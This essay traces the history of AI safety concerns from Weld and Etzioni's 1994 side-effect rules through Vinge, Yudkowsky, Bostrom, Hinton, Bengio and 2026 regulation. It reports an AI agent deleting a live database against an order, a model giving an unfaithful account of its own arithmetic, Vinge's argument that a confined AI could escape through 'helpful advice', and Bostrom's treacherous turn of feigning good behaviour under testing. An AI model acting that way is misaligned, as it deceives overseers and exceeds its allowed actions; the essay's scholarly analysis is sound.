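Berliner and Day knew that the chess table had given them no reason. Language models add a difficulty because they will give an explanation whenever somebody asks, and it may not match how they reached the answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

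True explanations may not help much either. In a 2023 paper cited by *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that explanations rarely help a person and an AI adviser decide better together than either would alone. They think an explanation helps when it lets the person check the advice. Operators at Three Mile Island needed to know whether the valve was shut more than they needed a fluent explanation of the control system.

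### Plans that do no damage

Weld had written about a different danger thirty years earlier. Weld and Etzioni (1994) took the title of *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They imagined a robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of the highway, and a program that frees disk space by deleting papers nobody has backed up. Wiener had worried that people would state the wrong purpose, but here the purpose is fine and the machines carry it out. They cause harm because their instructions don't mention what to avoid.

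Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of rule for a program that plans its actions in advance. A *dont-disturb* rule protects a condition C at every step:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ for every step j

Here W₀ is the world at the start, Wⱼ is the world after j actions, and θ picks out the thing the condition is about, such as one file. The sign ⊨ means that the condition holds in that world. Whatever satisfied the condition at the start must still satisfy it after each action, but the program need not repair existing violations. If the condition is that all of somebody's files are private, and one is already public, the program may leave it public but must not expose another.

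Under a *restore* rule, which is less strict, the program may uncompress a file to search it if it compresses the file again before finishing. The condition has to hold again only in the final world Wₙ, and not even then if the user's goal G requires otherwise. A direct order therefore overrides a restore rule, though it does not override a dont-disturb rule.

Suppose the program has to free disk space and could do so by deleting paper.tex, which is not on the backup tape. A dont-disturb rule protects files without backups, so the program tries four repairs before it adds the deletion to its plan.

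| Repair | What the program does | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Ignores an effect that was already true at the start | Fails, because the file still exists |
| Confront | Prevents the circumstances in which the action does harm | Fails, because deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | Changes something else so that the action no longer breaks the rule | Works, by copying the file to tape first |
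| Refuse | Drops the action and looks for another | Needed only if there is no tape |

Checking an action's effects against the rules takes little computation. The work grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the rules, so an action with 5 effects and rules with 20 terms need about 100 comparisons. Tidying up afterwards is less certain to work, because a program that plans the job first and the cleaning second may choose a method whose mess can't be removed, even though another method would have made none.

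Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that their guarantee held only if the program knew everything relevant about the world, nothing but its own actions could change that world, and every action had predictable effects. They left out most of the second half of Asimov's law. A robot that had to prevent all harm might refuse useful work and spend its time looking for accidents to prevent, and they expected people to find such a robot extremely annoying.

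### From tidy robots to side effects

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) calls the same problem "negative side effects" and gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase in its path to its goal. A designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but can't list everything else in an office that the robot should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested penalising any change to the robot's surroundings.

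In an invented example, a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box and loses 1 point for every second it takes. It can deliver the box in 3 seconds by a short route, breaking a vase on the way, or in 5 seconds by a longer route without breaking anything. The robot also receives a penalty for each object it moves or breaks, including the box.

| Penalty per object | Short route | Long route | Doing nothing | Robot's choice |
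|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 | break the vase |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | go round it |
| 6 | −5 | −1 | 0 | stay where it is |

Only a penalty between 2 and 5 gives the behaviour the designer wants. The designer also has to say what counts as a change. A robot that tries to keep the room as it was will also try to stop people from changing it. The designer can avoid this by comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be unsafe, for example when the robot is already carrying something heavy. Limiting the robot's influence instead is no simpler, because one standard measure counts a button that cuts power to a million houses as a single yes-or-no choice.

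Weld and Etzioni had run into the same problem. They saw that a robot required to restore everything, no matter who had changed it, would tidy up around people who were still working. Their most important open question was how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information, which is roughly where the later paper starts.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites Weld and Etzioni in a passage on earlier calls for safety work, noting that they wrote "over 20 years ago" and dealt mainly with classical planning. But its section on side effects credits a 2012 post by Stuart Armstrong on reduced impact, not their 1994 paper, and uses neither of that paper's rules. This looks like a courteous retrospective adoption. A group building software assistants for an office had already taken up the 1994 call to arms in the early 2000s.

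Later research followed the newer branch. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) both cite the 2016 agenda and Armstrong's work. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a small simulated world in which a program has to reach its destination without doing anything irreversible, and reports partial success with a method that treats the designer's stated reward as incomplete. It also notes that a program can't avoid side effects without knowing the value of everything around it. This requirement is discouraging because the method is meant to save designers from listing everything.

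Asimov's laws have also returned as instructions in plain English. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) gives an AI assistant a version of them to obey and check its answers against. *AutoRT* (2024) applies them to real robots, but removes the clause about inaction because the robots can do so little, and adds everyday rules, such as never lifting anything heavier than a book. *TrustAgent* (2024) notes that the laws may be too abstract to guide an agent in specific situations. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) uses the inaction clause, which Weld and Etzioni set aside, and describes a robot that plans to intercept a person walking towards danger. These papers could all have drawn on Asimov directly, so they don't show that Weld and Etzioni influenced anyone.

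The kind of file deletion imagined in 1994 has since happened. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. He later recovered the data. His instruction amounted to a dont-disturb rule, though it wasn't formally written as one, and nothing in the system forced the agent to follow it. A planner of the 1994 kind would have checked the deletion against the rule and refused, but unlike the agent, it could not have written the customer's software.

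## The people who kept the warnings in circulation, 1983–2015

Michie, Weld and Etzioni were AI researchers writing for other AI researchers, but people outside the field did the most to keep Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in circulation. Between 1983 and 2015 the idea passed from a science-fiction writer to an email list, a small charity and an Oxford philosopher, and it reached the AI laboratories with $10 million in funding.

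### Vernor Vinge and the prisoner in the house

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote novels and stories. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls a January 1983 article in the magazine Omni his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world will then pass beyond human understanding. Vinge was partly complaining as a novelist, because nobody could write a realistic story set after such an event.

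Vinge made the full argument ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast still has about four years to run. He added that he would be wrong if single brain cells did far more computing than most researchers believed. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever "wake up".

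Vinge quoted Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine, including the proviso that the machine be docile. He thought Good had understood the runaway growth in intelligence but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also remembered hearing in the 1960s of a rule of Good's, that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Vinge could not find where Good had written it and asked readers for help. People were therefore passing on at least one of Good's ideas by word of mouth while few cited his paper.

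Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), had proposed in 1986 that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, with limited access to data. A minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner. Given a few years of their own time, Vinge thought, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set them free.

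Speed alone doesn't prove this. Vinge himself doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight, and a fast prisoner might have no way out. The argument about advice is stronger. The masters keep the prisoner to get advice they can act on, and whenever they act on it, the prisoner affects the world outside. They could accept only answers they can check, such as mathematical proofs, but they would lose much of what they built the machine for.

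Drexler also suggested building rules into the machine's mind. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the unrestricted kind. This is Butler's argument about rivalry, which Vinge extended to governments. Even if every government feared the result, he wrote, a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He had hoped that improving human minds with networks and better interfaces would be a safer route, but when he reread his proposals, some of them frightened him too.

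### The Extropians

The Extropians, many of them in California, were an early organised branch of *transhumanism*, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. They hoped it would end ageing, enlarge the mind and take people into space. Their mailing list started in 1991, and according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, ideas that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed in public first came up there. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so it is hard to tell who first proposed each idea.

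In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's forecast of a singularity, because he thought conversations about the subject seldom stayed on one point long enough to examine it. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* collects the 13 comments he received and Vinge's response. Two weeks of open debate on the mailing list followed. A selection of posts from that debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes two by Vinge.

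Vinge told Strange Horizons, an online magazine, that people who think about technical progress run into the idea "for the most part independently". If so, the idea spread mostly through rediscovery. But in the most important case, a teenager got it from one of Vinge's books.

### Yudkowsky changes direction

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post to the Extropian list, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading the sentence about history reaching a kind of singularity. He thought Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. This was a revival in the strict sense. He was already on the list by November 1996, when he wrote to a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in Fortune magazine. In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) said that other members had talked about contacting the man, but that "actually DOING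 something" was apparently foreign to them.

At 18 he wanted the singularity to come soon, even if it went badly. In the 1998 post he accepted that superhuman minds might take people apart for spare atoms, simply because it was efficient. "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater," he asked, reasoning that humanity would die out eventually anyway.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out how to bring about superhuman intelligence quickly. It proposed a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than people and repeatedly redesigns itself. Yudkowsky wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology to destroy humanity unless a superhuman intelligence arrived first to prevent it. Good had opened his 1965 paper with much the same idea. Yudkowsky told supporters to oppose laws against AI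 research and to evade any that passed. In July 2000 he and others founded the Singularity Institute, the charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote a long proposal for making a self-improving AI friendly to people. He later concluded that he did not know how to do it, as he described in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). A reader's comment on the essay dates this change to late 2002. He had realised that he could do everything he was supposed to do and "Nature was still allowed to kill you". He stopped treating speed as the goal and decided that nobody should build such a machine before solving the problem of its aims.

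Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments that he thought a robust solution would take longer to find than a powerful AI would take to build. Anyone who insisted on solving the safety problem first would therefore lose the race, and their work would probably not affect the future. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, answered that there is no point in building AI sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Yudkowsky denied that safety could be a separate stage, writing that doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI".

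Legg has been right about the race so far, since companies have built very capable systems without a robust solution. His objection shows that caution by one small group changes little if others carry on, but it doesn't make winning the race without a solution any safer. The same objection would have supported rules for everybody at least as well as it supported a faster programme of his own.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper from the institute by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credits Good and Vinge and states the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky had changed the ideas he took from both men by making the machine's motives a research problem, one to solve before the machine was powerful enough to need containing.

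Some of the sharpest criticism of this programme came from Yudkowsky's own circle. In 2008, Hanson debated with him whether one project could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that claims it can improve its own tools in secret until it dominates most industries, and he asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Real firms usually buy most of their tools from other firms, which gain from the same improvements. Good's argument does not explain why machines that design machines would be different.

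### Bill Joy's call to stop

In 2000, while Yudkowsky was still trying to speed up AI development, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up the research that might lead to it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired that April, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots.

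Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a passage on people's growing dependence on machines. Readers learned only on the next page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage. Its argument is very close to the one in Butler's *Erewhon*. Joy never mentions Butler, though he quotes George Dyson's history *Darwin Among the Machines*, which takes its title from Butler's letter. He doesn't mention Wiener, Good or Vinge either, so any influence they had on him came through writers such as Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

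Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves. He pointed out that a bomb explodes only once, while one self-copying robot can become many. He also feared that small groups would be able to cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. He proposed "relinquishment", or limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, a counterexample to Vinge's claim that bans never hold. But Joy admitted that the new technologies were mostly commercial and that inspectors would need access on a scale nobody had tried.

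Many people he spoke to did not dispute the danger. They told him that experts had already written about it and that his arguments were "old hat". This is an odd reason to dismiss a warning, since an argument's age does not show that it is wrong.

Within weeks, Brown and Duguid (2000) gave Joy a proper answer in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. They accused Joy of "tunnel vision" for seeing technologies advance but leaving out the people who steer them. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, regulators and treaties then slowed nuclear power drastically, and consumers were already doing the same to genetically modified food. Brown and Duguid also thought prophets like Joy help to prevent what they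 predict because people act on the warning, which would mean that a warning that works later looks mistaken.

Their argument about robots was weaker. They wrote that robots could not learn "in any significant way", and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with a five-year-old's command of language. This was their main reason for calling worries about robots premature. It was a fair description in 2000, but it no longer holds. Their social argument has held up better. However, the forces they credit with slowing nuclear power include the worried neighbours of Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, who objected after accidents, whereas Joy feared accidents that would leave no time to object.

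Others disagreed with Joy's remedy more than with his fears. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil thought the technologies were inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and oversight. Michael Dertouzos of MIT, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, said people could not agree even in hindsight whether cars had been a good thing, so they could hardly judge inventions in advance. He added that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on the Extropians' website, scolded Joy for not reading the people who had already thought about these questions.

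### What the experts thought in 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of the field. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who had written the 1994 paper on Asimov's First Law with Weld. Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were not members, but the panel's terms of reference named Good and Vinge, so it was responding to their warning.

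The panel's members talked by email and telephone for several months and met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. They chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. One of the panel's three groups suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable.

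The interim report gives little of that reasoning. Its clearest hint is a comparison with 1975, when biologists faced a sudden new power to alter genes. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI, by contrast, had progressed gracefully, and that its researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing. This was a reasonable ground for calm about the next few years, but it gave little indication of what would happen if the pace changed. The report includes no vote or probabilities, so readers can't tell from it how many members disagreed.

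The panel took some of the concerns seriously. Its members agreed that more research on verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion to help study how likely one was. They also foresaw malicious software that could learn and reason, and asked for work on defences before criminals built such software.

About five years later Selman, the panel's co-chair, reported that many researchers had changed their minds. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides published by the Future of Life Institute, he recalled that the warnings had come "from outside AI" and that the panel had found them too alarmist. He said that machines had since begun to see and hear, after fifty years of trying, so researchers could apply planning and reasoning methods that had always required someone else to supply the perception. He admitted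 that the field had not predicted the success of neural networks and that many researchers had given up on them.

On one of his slides, Selman recommends "Friendly AI by design" and puts Russell's name after it. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term. The slide shows how an outsider's idea can enter a field under a respected insider's name, though Selman may have been recommending Russell's approach under a label he had picked up elsewhere.

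### From Bostrom's papers to *Superintelligence*

Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had taken part in the Extropians' discussions, set out the concern in academic papers. In 1998 he argued that superintelligence might arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. In 2002 he published a classification of existential risks. It popularized the term and included a badly programmed superintelligence among the risks. He described the paperclip machine in a paper the following year. In 2005 he became director of the new Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

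Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) quotes Good's paragraph as perhaps the first clear statement of the intelligence explosion, and draws heavily on Yudkowsky's work on motives. In an endnote, Bostrom says that Wiener, unlike other pioneers, gave thought to danger, and quotes his sentence about purpose two years before Russell's group did. Bostrom treats Wiener as a forerunner but builds nothing on his work, so this is another retrospective adoption.

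Bostrom added a systematic argument that the problem would be hard. In what he called the "treacherous turn", a machine that has bad aims and understands its position behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise change it or switch it off. It acts on its real aims only when nobody can stop it, so good behaviour in testing, even over years, is weaker evidence than it seems. *AI Risk & Opportunity* found the idea in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a program fakes its own death and gathers strength in secret. Bostrom's argument assumes that the machine can plan far ahead and hide what it is doing. Good behaviour is stronger evidence where people can inspect the machine's reasoning or catch early, clumsy attempts at deception.

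In August 2014 Elon Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes".

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

In 2014 the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others started a charity called the Future of Life Institute. In the first days of 2015 it held a conference in San Juan, to which it invited leading AI researchers and the people who had been worrying about superintelligence. It kept journalists out so that the researchers could speak freely.

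The open letter that followed was mild. It called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and did not mention extinction. An accompanying paper on research priorities discussed superintelligence and quoted both the 2009 panel's scepticism and its call for more research. Thousands of people eventually signed the letter, among them Russell, Horvitz, Selman, Stephen Hawking and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Somebody who thought an intelligence explosion impossible could have signed it, so the number of signatures doesn't measure support for Bostrom's argument, though it does show that researchers no longer minded being publicly associated with the people who made it.

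A few days later Musk gave $10 million for a research programme. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute announced about $7 million in grants for 37 projects, partly funded by the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a centre on AI policy under Bostrom. Thomas Dietterich, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman, who had all sat on the AAAI panel, also received grants. The programme was the first to offer researchers a large sum specifically for making AI safe.

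### Money and belief

Critics argue that wealth and ideology explain this revival better than evidence does. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made this case in a 2024 article, "The TESCREAL bundle". They trace both the race to build human-level AI and the warnings about it to one family of beliefs, including transhumanism, Extropianism and *longtermism*, the view that improving the very long-term future is a top moral priority. They argue that billionaires who share these beliefs have paid to make them look like science, and that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI companies already do.

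The history gives them a good deal of support. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both came out of the Extropians' discussions. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that his plan needed "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley", and he included a section on spreading the right ideas. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, became one of the Singularity Institute's largest donors. He was also one of the first investors in DeepMind, whose founders had met him through the institute's 2010 conference, so the same network funded both the warnings about machine intelligence and a company trying to build it. Yudkowsky also forecast an enormously powerful machine both when he hoped for it and when he feared it, which is what one would expect if the belief had come before the evidence.

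Longtermism can also make evidence seem less necessary. In 2013 Bostrom supposed that the earth could support a billion people for another billion years, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives on average, or 100 million. With stakes that high, someone could justify work on AI risk even if the chance that it would help were absurdly small. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay complained of this in the comments, comparing his reasoning to Pascal's wager. Carl Shulman replied there that other dangers compete for the money. People can calculate the risk from asteroids and pay to reduce it, so if the risk from AI were small enough, the same reasoning would be a case for spending on asteroids instead. A longtermist therefore still needs evidence that AI is the larger danger.

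Some critics ridiculed the warnings. The journalist introducing the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* counted Yudkowsky among smart people who believe preposterous things, along with a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

The usual reply to the criticism is that an argument's truth doesn't depend on who funds it. Vinge's prisoner would be just as hard to contain if a billionaire had paid for the paper. The reply is correct, and it applies equally to critics of AI safety who work for companies that sell AI. Not every funder was convinced at first. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute to donors because its argument seemed to be "skipping important steps". He later led Open Philanthropy, which helped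 pay for the 2015 grants.

Transhumanism also fails to explain the most important change, Yudkowsky's turn to caution, because it had led him to hurry. He became cautious when he found that he could not solve the problem of the machine's aims, an unwelcome discovery for someone who had wanted the singularity since his teens. Years after Thiel had begun giving money, Selman said the main reason his colleagues changed their minds was progress in machine perception.

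People sometimes claim too much for this reply. Donors can't make an argument true, but they can decide which arguments people hear and which problems researchers work on. After 2015 a computer scientist could win a grant for studying how an AI system might escape control, so the growing number of researchers studying the problem was no longer independent evidence that it was serious.

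## From minority view to official concern, 2016–2026

In 2015, a few months after the Puerto Rico conference, Nick Bostrom spoke to AI researchers at the Royal Society in London. The keynote speaker was Geoffrey Hinton, whose group at the University of Toronto had built the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he also doubted that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. He said that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, although a baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond.

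Hinton therefore accepted the main premise of the warning eight years before he became its best-known advocate. He did not think it was urgent because he thought the machine was at least 55 years away.

### Hinton and the advantage of being digital

On 1 May 2023 Hinton, then 75, announced that he had resigned from Google. Taylor (2023) reports in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* that he wanted to talk about AI safety without worrying about Google's business, and that he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. His recollections of his earlier view vary. Rothman (2023) writes in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built* that Hinton had imagined success might come in a century, while ABC 17 News reports that he used to say 30 to 50 years and now says five to 20. His 2015 estimate falls between these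 two recollections and deserves the most weight, because he made it at the time.

Hinton changed his view partly because of what language models could do. Google's PaLM impressed him by explaining why a joke was funny, according to Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*. He later tried ChatGPT on a line he had sent to Fox News, that its name was "an oxy moron". The program explained that he was calling the channel fake and, when he pointed out the space, that he was also calling it addictive, like the drug OxyContin. The plain version of the joke is old, so the program's training data may have included explanations of it, but it is less likely to have included the pun on the drug.

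The other part came from his own work. In an interview quoted in the notes page *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said he changed his mind because of his research at Google, where he was looking for analogue hardware that could run language models on much less power. Comparing analogue and digital hardware persuaded him that digital machines had an advantage he had underrated. He set out the argument in a Cambridge lecture on 25 May 2023, summarised in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

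| | Digital network | Brain or analogue network |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | high | very low |
| When the hardware fails | another machine can run the same network | the knowledge is lost |
| Passing on knowledge | copies average their changes | a learner imitates a teacher, slowly |
| Learning procedure | backpropagation | no known procedure scales as well |

*Backpropagation* works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. Hinton stressed the third row. Suppose two copies of a network both have a connection with a strength of 0.50. One copy reads medical records and would raise the strength by 0.04, while the other reads court judgments and would lower it by 0.02. If both move to the average, 0.51, each has learned something from documents it never saw. Thousands of copies can share learning this way, but two people can't,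 because their brains are wired differently and the connection strengths in one would be useless to the other.

Hinton's argument predates his alarm. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes a 2022 paper in which he had already called digital knowledge "immortal" because it survives the hardware. But that paper was about building cheaper computers, and he presented mortal computers as a promising way to save energy.

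Hinton concluded more from the argument than it supports. It shows that digital systems can pool what they learn, which is a good reason to expect them to know more than any person, but it doesn't show that they will also reason better. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton pointed out that language models have far fewer connections than a brain but know a thousand times as much. Some of that extra knowledge may reflect a better learning procedure, but some must come from reading far more than anybody could in a lifetime.

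It also doesn't explain why a machine would seek control. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton answered that an effective system must be able to set its own subgoals, as a traveller who wants to reach America must first get to an airport. He expected machines to seek more control because it helps with almost any goal. Omohundro had made nearly the same argument in 2008. Hinton called himself a "latecomer" to the risks and said that others had talked about them much more than he had, but the only person he cited on motive in that interview was a European Commission official.

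Hinton had no remedy to offer in 2023. In the abstract for a November talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) wrote that people probably could not stop a superintelligence that wanted control, so the most urgent research was on making sure it never wanted it. He thought stopping AI development might be rational but would not happen, given competition between Google and Microsoft and between America and China. Two years later, Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton had proposed giving AI models "maternal instincts". The idea goes back to the baby and its mother, the one exception he had allowed in 2015, but the proposal does not include a way to produce such instincts.

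### The book that did not persuade Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. He describes his own change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which presents Wiener's problem at length, before it was published. He recalls that he understood Russell's reasoning intellectually but went on believing that AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI seemed to him "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat.

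When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, but within a month or two its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him. The program had mastered language, which he had not expected, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, apparently without any new principle. He had spent two years working on a method to close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between five and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

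Bengio also credits Hinton's Cambridge lecture with explaining why human-level AI would automatically become superhuman. The lecture can't have started Bengio's change of mind, because two months earlier he had signed an open letter calling for a pause.

He illustrates Hinton's point with the speed of speech, about 39 bits a second. A hypothetical network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits. Reading them aloud at that speed would take about 1,300 years, while a connection carrying 100 billion bits a second would transmit them in 16 seconds. The comparison overstates the machine's advantage, since a few spoken words ("the bridge is down") can matter more than millions of tiny adjustments to the weights. But the gap is so large that this objection narrows it without closing it.

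Bengio suspects that he looked away partly because it is painful to think that one's life's work might do great harm. TIME reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. Psychology could equally make his new view suspect, as he admits, since a dramatic conversion has attractions too. But both men gave up a flattering view of their own work, and neither had much to gain by it. Their accounts also agree on the main point, that they had known the argument about control for years and acted when they saw machines do things they had expected much later.

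### An open letter, a statement and a summit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories, in the letter Bengio signed, to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, but no leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

On 30 May Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading laboratories. The statement gave no reasons, probability or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. That made the list of signatories impressive, but it also makes the list poor evidence of what any of them believed in detail.

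Politicians took it up quickly. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in a critical review of the literature on existential risk. In November Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that acknowledged a potential for catastrophic harm and mentioned problems of control among the causes. The same month, according to *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are Playing Dice*, Bengio was commissioned to lead the first international report on the state of the science.

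The 2026 edition of that report concludes that current systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Bostrom had made this argument on theoretical grounds in 2014. Experts still disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

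Governments can act without settling that disagreement. Bengio illustrates this with two physicists who disagreed in 1939 about a nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi gave it a 10 per cent chance and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Scientists should avoid claiming too much, but if a government waits for them to agree, it may be too late for precautions to work.

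### How far the concern reached by October 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the warning had wide public attention. Employees of AI companies published an open letter in July. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. A company could take only the first of these steps alone. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026), Anthropic committed itself to that step, Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". A few days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

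Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names suggest that "safety" had lost political favour, but both bodies continued to test advanced models.

Some AI safety duties are now law. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice that explains how to comply lists loss of control as one of these risks. Bengio, who had warned of it, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, so his influence is easy to trace. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Its definition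 of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, a small amount for a company that spends billions on computing. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

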